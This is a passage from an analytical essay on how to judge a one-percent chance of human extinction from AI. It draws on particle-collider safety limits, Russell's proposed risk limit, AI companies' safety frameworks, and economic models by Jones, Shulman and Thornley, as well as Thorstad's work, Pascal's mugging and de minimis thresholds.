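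All of the committee's upper bounds would have to be about three times higher to hold with 95% confidence. They correspond to a strangelet rate at which the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet, on average, in its lifetime. At that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving (*e*^−1), so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a rate with 95% confidence, the expected number has to be about three, since *e*^−3 is roughly 5%.

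After Kent complained, the committee revised its paper. In the new version, the committee no longer called the bounds comfortable and explicitly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation on the basis of the revised paper. In April 2003, almost three years after the first collisions, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

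CERN faced the same question about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008. De Rújula's group had examined the heavy-ion experiment planned there and considered its own bounds inadequate. That year, a new CERN safety group argued that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and far more on other bodies, without harm, and concluded that the collider was safe. Like Brookhaven's committee, it did not say what probability would have led it to advise against switching the machine on.

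### Kent's limit

Kent thought somebody should set such a limit before the next dangerous experiment, and he used British policy on radioactive waste to show how strict it might be. Operators of a disposal site had to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million. The accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent took five as a representative toll. If a one-in-a-million chance of killing five people is the most that anyone should impose, the chance of killing six billion should be about a billion times smaller. That gives a limit of about 10^−15, or one in a million billion, per year.

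This counts only people alive today. Kent also made what he called a crude calculation for future generations. If ten billion people, each living a hundred years, occupied the Earth for another billion years, extinction now would prevent about 10^17 lives. Including these lives lowers the limit to 10^−22 per year.

A one percent risk by 2100 works out to 1 in 7,400 a year, which is more than 100 billion times Kent's looser limit. I would not put much weight on that multiple, because the chance of a mistake in any human argument is far larger than one in a million billion (10^−15). Kent considers the objection that limits like his would halt science, and replies that careful work could have lowered the RHIC bounds a great deal before the machine started. That is probably true, but such work could not have lowered them to 10^−15. His calculation is better read as showing that it is inconsistent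 for a society to regulate nuclear waste this strictly and also call a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing the planet comfortable.

### Two rules from asteroids

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a more lenient rule, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. Astronomers put the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth at about one in 100 million a year. Such an impact might well kill everyone, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year.

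Kent rejects the rule, although it is appealing because it compares a new danger with one that people already live with. He points out that everyone now alive will almost certainly die of natural causes within 120 years, and that this would not excuse an industry that killed another 10,000 people a year. Governments also try to reduce the risk from asteroids rather than simply accept it, paying astronomers to look for them and engineers to work out how to deflect them.

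The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories that works with the United Nations, issues a formal warning when an object more than about ten metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4, some 40 to 90 metres wide, would hit in December 2032 rose above 1%. The network issued a warning, and observers gave the asteroid priority on large telescopes. The estimate peaked at 3.1% in February. Within a week, new measurements of the orbit lowered it to a few thousandths of a percent.

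The asteroid 2024 YR4 never threatened humanity. At worst it could have devastated a city, and much of the area where it might have landed was ocean. Yet an international body treats a one-percent chance of a disaster on that scale, almost eight years ahead, as a reason to alert every government. The threshold is for deciding when to warn people and look harder, so a 0.9% risk isn't necessarily acceptable. Astronomers also needed only a few more nights of observation to determine whether the asteroid would hit Earth, an advantage that AI forecasters lack.

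### Russell's limit for AI

The best-known attempt to set a limit for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell supposes that society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year. Because extinction is much worse, he sets its acceptable chance lower, at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concludes that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

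He does not state the current risk behind that multiple. Whitworth lists undated estimates by company heads, including 25% from Amodei and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. The arithmetic works if the risk is about 10% spread over a century, though other assumptions give other multiples. A 10% risk over a century is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion.

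| Assumed chance of extinction from AI | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% within ten years | 1 in 95 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% over a century | 1 in 950 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1% within ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,400 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

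Someone who rejects the 10% figure and believes there is a one percent chance of extinction by 2100 can therefore divide Russell's multiple by about seven, but AI would still be at least 14,000 times too dangerous by his standard. To meet even the looser of his two limits, the total chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 1.35 million. Choosing a lower forecast from those now available makes little difference to the conclusion, so a critic would do better to dispute the limit.

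Russell's limit is open to criticism, and his numbers have changed. In *Germansplaining*, Koch reports that Russell, in a talk in Munich in January 2026, put the acceptable chance of a meltdown at one in a million a year, ten times higher than in the interview. The limit for extinction was one in 100 million, and the risk admitted by some chief executives was one in ten, which is ten million times higher. That multiple is right only if one in ten is the risk for a single year, which would mean about a 65% chance of extinction within a decade. The executives' figures were totals, so the comparison mixes a total risk with a yearly limit.

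Actual reactor regulation is also looser than either of Russell's starting points. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does, gives between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A one percent chance of extinction by 2100 is then 14 to 140 times too high. That multiple is far smaller than the one in the headline, but an engineer would still shut down a reactor that was 14 times over its limit.

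The step from meltdown to extinction errs in the other direction. A meltdown might kill nobody, or some thousands of people over many years, while extinction would kill more than eight billion. This step makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter, whereas Kent's reasoning would make it millions of times stricter.

Russell also has an argument that does not depend on reactors. In testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes, he said the risk should be comparable to or better than the background risk from asteroids. He thought the human race would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". Kent's objections to the asteroid test apply here too, but they are that the test is too lenient, so they don't support the view that one percent is low enough.

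Showing that a system meets the limit is the harder problem. Russell wants developers to prove, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. Reactor engineers can attempt this because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Russell testified that a reliable percentage for extinction would be very difficult to produce, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. If so, no developer could currently pass his test, however safe its system was. His limit would work as a ban on the most capable systems until the science improves, which is a policy he openly supports.

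### What AI companies promise instead

AI companies have mostly set limits on what their models can do rather than on the probability of disaster. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this a capability threshold. A risk threshold would instead set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm.

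Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were the more principled of the two. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to measure a risk and then decide that it is acceptable. It also lets engineers replace one safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays below the limit. But estimates of AI risk were highly unreliable, and a company that had to stay below a limit would have a motive to produce low estimates. Somebody would also have to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits.

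They recommended a compromise in which companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. They added that regulators had the best claim to choose the risk threshold. This seems sensible, but it works only if somebody chooses one. Without it, a capability threshold may be far too lax or needlessly strict, and outsiders can't tell which.

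None of the twelve AI companies reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for setting one. The paper graded the companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

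Some companies set only part of a limit. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of such harm would be acceptable. Elon Musk's company xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not say how much risk of losing control of its own systems it would tolerate. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the danger most relevant to extinction, that a model might pursue aims of its own, saying its thresholds there were still exploratory.

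Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company could be more careful than its policy suggests. But any company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and if it doesn't write that level down, the public cannot object to it or notice when it rises. Several of the policies also judged risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

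The law has not set a limit either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety framework with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under the code, companies define tiers of risk by capability, may add estimates of probability, and decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, but sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

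AI companies changed their policies in 2026, but did not move towards a numerical limit on the risk. In February, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped an earlier commitment to hold back training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. In April, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observed that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often departed from established risk management, in which an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before it measures anything.

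Russell has kept asking governments to make that decision. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he urged them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He was due to appear as an expert witness when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial that spring. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred him from discussing extinction in front of the jury.

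## What does one percent amount to as an expected loss?

Limits such as Kent's and Russell's can show that a risk is too high, but not how much it is worth paying to lower it. To work that out, economists and decision theorists usually start from the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a one-percent chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 83 million lives, roughly the population of Germany. Over the 74 years to the end of 2100, that averages 1.1 million deaths a year, close to the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

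This average is rough because an extinction in 2090 would mostly kill people not yet born, and many of today's adults would already have died of other causes.

The reason for multiplying is easiest to see with smaller numbers. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an article on Utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but on average it saves ten. If thousands of donors faced this choice separately, those who picked the second charity would almost certainly save far more people in total than those who picked the first.

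Extinction can happen only once, so this long-run argument does not apply to it. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes another defence, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising the average of some measure of value. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Someone who breaks the conditions may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain. The measure of value need not be a count of lives, so a person can consistently hold that losing all 8.3 billion people is much more than a hundred times as bad as losing 83 million.

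### What a measure removes

No single measure would remove the whole expected loss of 83 million lives, so the case for funding a measure depends on how much of that loss it would prevent. Gowers gives an example when explaining why he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

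He means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. Lowering a one-percent risk by 0.1% of itself, from 1% to 0.999%, would save 83,000 expected lives, a hundredth as many. People often confuse the two kinds of reduction, and the difference matters more when the estimate is low. A cut of 0.1 points removes a hundredth of the danger for someone who puts the risk at 10%, but a tenth for someone who puts it at 1%, which is a lot to expect from one institute. Each point removed saves as many expected lives under either estimate, but under the lower one there are fewer points to remove and they may be harder to remove.

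### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to turn this reasoning into a spending estimate. Jones, a Stanford economist, at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans cut back economic activity so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If people gave up that much to avoid a 0.3% risk, a one-percent risk of everyone dying might justify giving up at least as much.

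Jones acknowledges that few people think the country chose the 4% carefully, so he adds a second argument. American agencies consider it worth spending about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, removing a one-percent risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. Average GDP per person is about $85,000, so the country should be willing to give up more than a year's output. Spread over ten to twenty years, this comes to 5–10% of income a year.

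Applying the $10 million figure to a one-percent risk is a stretch, because economists mostly estimate it from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, such as whether to take a dangerous job for extra pay. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger. Jones allows for this in a formal model where each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the one before.

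In the model, a typical American spends some share of income on reducing the risk every year for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. If *g* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*g*].

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year of GDP would eliminate. Jones's central case sets δ₀ at 1% and the other two at one half. Spending a year of GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%. He gives no weight to future generations.

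With these settings, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best amount is 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large and 23.2% if it is twice as large. It is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Since nobody knows the true settings, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

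The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. A person earning $85,000 who gave up 15.8% of it for ten years would pay about $134,000, which is more than the $100,000 that removing the entire one-percent risk is worth. In return, the risk would fall by only a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equation for the best level of spending compares the cost of one year's spending with the safety gained from ten years of it. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the central case is zero.

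This weakens the paper's numbers more than its argument for spending, because the central case is pessimistic about what money can achieve. Jones assumes that spending a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk, which is half of the part that can be removed at all. If it could remove a little over 80% of that part, the first dollar would pay for itself. The first few billion dollars would also probably reduce the risk more per dollar than a $31 trillion programme would on average. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as unsure of the right number but confident that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That more modest claim still holds despite the problem with the units, provided there are useful things to spend the money on.

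The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that in a pandemic the deaths are plain to see and the cost of staying at home is well defined, whereas the nature of an investment in AI safety is much less clear. Many proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it, so their cost includes delayed benefits from AI. (Jones takes up the trade-off between growth and risk in an earlier paper.) Lashkari also objects that the model has people decide once, when in reality they would learn about the danger over time. Learning could favour spending less now and more later, or spending early on research that shows how large the risk is.

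### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by starting from a list of measures and asking whether they are worth the price. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about one percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

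Their programme includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the 330 million Americans, so a reduction of that size would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

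Shulman and Thornley then choose assumptions that weaken their case. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, which makes the total benefit $1.27 trillion. They also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounted by 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About four-fifths of it would go to Americans already alive, so the spending would be worthwhile even to voters who care only about themselves and their contemporaries.

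The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely, but they offer no measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.062 points, so if it reduced the risk by only 0.05 points, half their minimum estimate, its cost would exceed its benefits.

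Most of the difference from Jones's central case comes from assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. Under Jones's formula, $400 billion would lower a one-percent risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect. Part of the gap arises because they consider a larger total risk from three sources, but neither paper has data on how much each dollar reduces risk.

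At most $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI, while about $300 billion is for pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is one percent, spread evenly over the years, that reduction is a little over a hundredth of the coming decade's risk. This seems achievable, and it supports spending $10 billion much better than it supports spending 8% of GDP.

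### People who are not yet born

The calculations so far count only people alive today, or nearly so. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, retells the best-known argument for this view, which Derek Parfit made in 1984. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The second war would cause only about 1% more deaths, but Parfit held that it would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while there would be no more people after the second.

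*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes a calculation similar to Kent's, but assumes one billion people on Earth at a time instead of ten billion, which gives 10^16 lives over the next billion years. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. On the same assumptions, a one-percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, more than a million times the 83 million.

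Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that Bostrom's figure assumes humanity will survive every other danger. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction per century would have to be below about two in a million. Preventing extinction in this century does not guarantee a billion years, because something else may well cause it in a later one.

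In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. At 1% it can expect 99, and at 0.1% nearly a thousand. Eliminating this century's risk adds exactly one century to the average in every case, because a higher risk makes losing the future more likely but also makes that future shorter on average, and the two effects cancel out.

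On Thorstad's model, the expected loss is no longer astronomical, but it is still large. A century with 8.3 billion people contains 830 billion years of life. The 83 million expected deaths among people alive today, at about forty remaining years each, come to 3.3 billion years. Counting future people therefore makes removing a one-percent risk about 250 times as valuable as it would be if we counted only people alive today. The model also implies that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth twenty times as much if the risk is 1% a century as it is if the risk is 20%, because humanity can expect a longer future when the risk is lower.

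The value rises further if the danger is temporary. Some writers think humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Preventing extinction now would then secure a very long future, and Bostrom's reasoning would regain much of its force. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the background risk may be much lower than 0.1% a year in any case, which would also lengthen the expected future.

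Others deny that it is a loss if people are never born, and arithmetic can't settle that disagreement. Shulman and Thornley leave future people out for a practical reason. They argue that a government that gave future people full weight would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would remove it.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying vast stakes by small probabilities can also lead to absurd results. In a story by Bostrom that Kosonen retells, a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but he cannot put the chance of magic at exactly zero. If the expected value of paying is still too low, the stranger can promise more days. Pascal calculates the expected value and hands over his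 money.

In a later version, a stranger in a pub warns Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will end humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the pub's ale is developing the vaccine and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save the world by buying the stranger a pint. A sceptic may ask why expected loss would justify spending billions on AI safety but not buying the pint.

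One difference from Pascal's mugging is the size of the probability. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nobody thinks a driver who fastens a seat belt for such a trip is the victim of a mugging. A driver would have to travel five million miles to face a one-percent chance of death. Pascal's stranger relies on a probability too small for anyone to estimate, and he makes up for it by raising the stakes as high as he likes. A forecaster who says one percent cannot do this, because the number of people alive is fixed.

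The comparison to Pascal's mugging has more force against a single person's contribution. One researcher might have a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference between extinction and survival. Counting only people alive today, that is worth about eight lives, which is a lot for one career but not absurd. Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, it is worth ten million, and almost any sacrifice would seem justified. The problem comes from the size of the future, so someone who finds this intolerable can exclude future lives and still count the expected loss of 83 million people alive today.

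Small contributions can also add up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of voting. One person's chance of deciding a large election may be around one in a million, but if everyone dismissed such a chance, nobody would vote. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it, that together would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignored that tiny chance, the asteroid would hit Earth.

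### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would justify refusing the mugger by ignoring any probability below a certain level. This resembles the regulators' de minimis rule, but the philosophers treat it as a general principle of rational choice. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the eighteenth century to explain why no sensible person would pay a fortune to play a game whose average prize is infinite. In the game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss.

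The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people do not worry about. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Kosonen reports that Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a little less than the chance of fifty tails in a row. Monton allows others to choose differently, within reason. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) quotes the philosopher Martin Peterson, who declines to name an exact threshold but thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

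| Probability to ignore | One percent by 2100 | One year's share (1 in 7,400) | One day's share (1 in 2.7 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 100 times above | 1.4 times above | 270 times below |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 1,400 times above | 20 times above | 19 times below |
| Peterson: 1 in a trillion | 10 billion times above | 140 million times above | 370,000 times above |
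| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion times above | 270 billion times above | 740 million times above |

One percent by 2100 is at least a hundred times too large to ignore under any of these rules. But the last column shows that someone who considered the danger one day at a time could ignore it every day under Buffon's rule or Condorcet's, and so ignore it for the rest of the century. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A man with a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each day would never make a will if he ignored that risk every day, even though he has a 31% chance of dying within ten years.

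### One risk in two hundred pieces

The same thing can happen when an analyst divides the risk into scenarios. Suppose the analyst splits the one-percent risk by ten ways AI might kill everyone, four kinds of developer whose system might do it, and five periods between now and 2100. That makes 200 scenarios. If they are equally likely and no two can both happen, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, half of Buffon's limit, and an expected loss of 415,000 deaths. The analyst correctly finds that every scenario is below the limit and crosses them all out. The calculated expected loss falls from 83 million deaths to zero, although the risk itself has not changed.

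Monton's limit is harder to get under because it would take more than 20 trillion scenarios, but a detailed enough description would do it. Kosonen gives the example of extinction by an asteroid between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. Almost any event becomes negligible if described precisely enough, so a rule that ignores small probabilities needs a principle for deciding how precisely to describe events.

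Lundgren and Stefánsson make a related argument by dividing a population into groups. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a thousand towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to worry about it. Each town faces about a 1% chance of a single death. If every town ignores that risk as too small to matter, together they have ignored about ten deaths that are almost certain to happen. Avoiding this would mean judging the risk for the whole population, over time, along with all the other risks people will face. No regulator could carry out such an assessment, and the point of ignoring risks below a cut-off was to save effort.

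They also object to completely ignoring small risks even when the calculation is easy. Two playground paints might be identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. A strict cut-off would rate the two as equally good, but the safer paint is clearly better.

Defenders of cut-offs have tried to repair them. Kosonen describes a version that ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. The 200 scenarios would then sit together near the bottom, and their combined one percent would be far too large to ignore. But someone who follows this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any method of deciding which small probabilities to ignore either brings back conclusions as extreme as the mugger's or leads people to prefer A to B, B to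 C and C to A. A cut-off may still be useful in practice. Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, defend it on those grounds, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

Nobody has a fully satisfactory answer to Pascal's mugger, with or without a cut-off below which probabilities are ignored. But the dispute is about probabilities far smaller than one percent, and none of the proposed rules would let anyone ignore a one-percent chance of extinction without first dividing it into smaller risks.

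### Treating one percent as certain

The opposite mistake is to act as if a one-percent chance were a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* that the American vice-president Dick Cheney argued for doing so soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials were discussing whether Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a one-percent chance of it, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

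Cheney was right that a one-percent chance of a disaster can require action before anyone has proof. But his rule of treating that chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred, which for extinction turns 83 million expected deaths into 8.3 billion. Suppose a government could remove the one-percent risk from AI only by starting a war that was sure to kill 500 million people. Cheney's rule would favor the war because it counts 8.3 billion people as saved. In expectation, the war would prevent only 83 million deaths, about a sixth of the number it would cause.

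The rule also fails when both options carry a risk of extinction. Suppose that halting AI also carried a one-percent chance of extinction, perhaps because humanity would lack a defence against an engineered plague. A government that treated both chances as certain would conclude that everyone will die whatever it does, and would have no reason to prefer either course. If the chance of extinction from halting were only 0.2%, halting would have the lower expected loss, other things being equal.

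The doctrine treats any chance of at least one percent as a certainty, so a follower would also see no point in reducing a large risk unless the remaining chance fell below one percent. A safety programme that lowered the probability of extinction from 50% to 1% would count as having achieved nothing, even though it would have reduced expected deaths by about four billion.

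## Could the benefits of AI justify a one-percent chance?

Russell's limit and the expected loss of 83 million lives both leave out AI's possible benefits. Large enough benefits could make even a one-percent chance of extinction acceptable.

The case for accepting a one-percent chance of extinction is stronger than it may sound. That chance amounts to 83 million deaths on average. About 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which adds up to 83 million in sixteen months. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, waiting two years for a perfectly safe version would lead to more deaths on average than taking the risk now. AI might also make people much richer and help protect them from engineered plagues or nuclear war.

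### Growth against survival

Before estimating what to spend on safety, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version of the paper in 2024.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. For simplicity, the whole gain and the whole risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy their new standard of living for ever. Another year is worth having as long as

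δ × v ≤ g.

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is yearly growth, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets v at 6. With δ at 1% and g at 10%, another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so v rises. They should stop using AI when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

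How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being however rich a person already is. v then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction over those years is 33%.

Economists measure risk aversion with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more risk-averse. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, even with unlimited wealth. People should run the AI for only four and a half years if γ is 2, at a total risk of 4%, and for about two and a half years if γ is 3, at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and gaining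 10%, so nobody with any of these preferences should switch it on.

A one-percent risk every year adds up to more than a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, which is far higher than most forecasters estimate. Jones's second model is closer to their estimates. It assumes that people face a single risk when they adopt AI, and that the economy then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The table gives the highest one-off chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

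| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

One percent is below every figure in the table, but it is close to the lowest one for growth alone. Jones stops at a γ of 3, and using 4 in his formula gives 0.99% for the first column. Someone a little more cautious than the people in his bottom row should therefore refuse a one-percent risk of extinction, even for an economy that grows five times as fast.

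Longer lives change the answer much more than extra money does. Halving the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If a person's annual risk of dying is cut by half a percentage point, the reduction offsets a one-percent risk of extinction in two years. Jones attributes the difference to units, because lower mortality and extinction both change the chance of being alive, whereas the value of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

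The model leaves out some reasons for caution. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones notes that many people would disagree and would accept less risk. His first model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allowed for 2% growth without it and found that, with nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

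### A patient who will die anyway

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres its argument on longer lives. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation considered by a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers use. The patient will soon die without the operation, and he argues that everyone now alive will likewise die within some decades without superintelligence.

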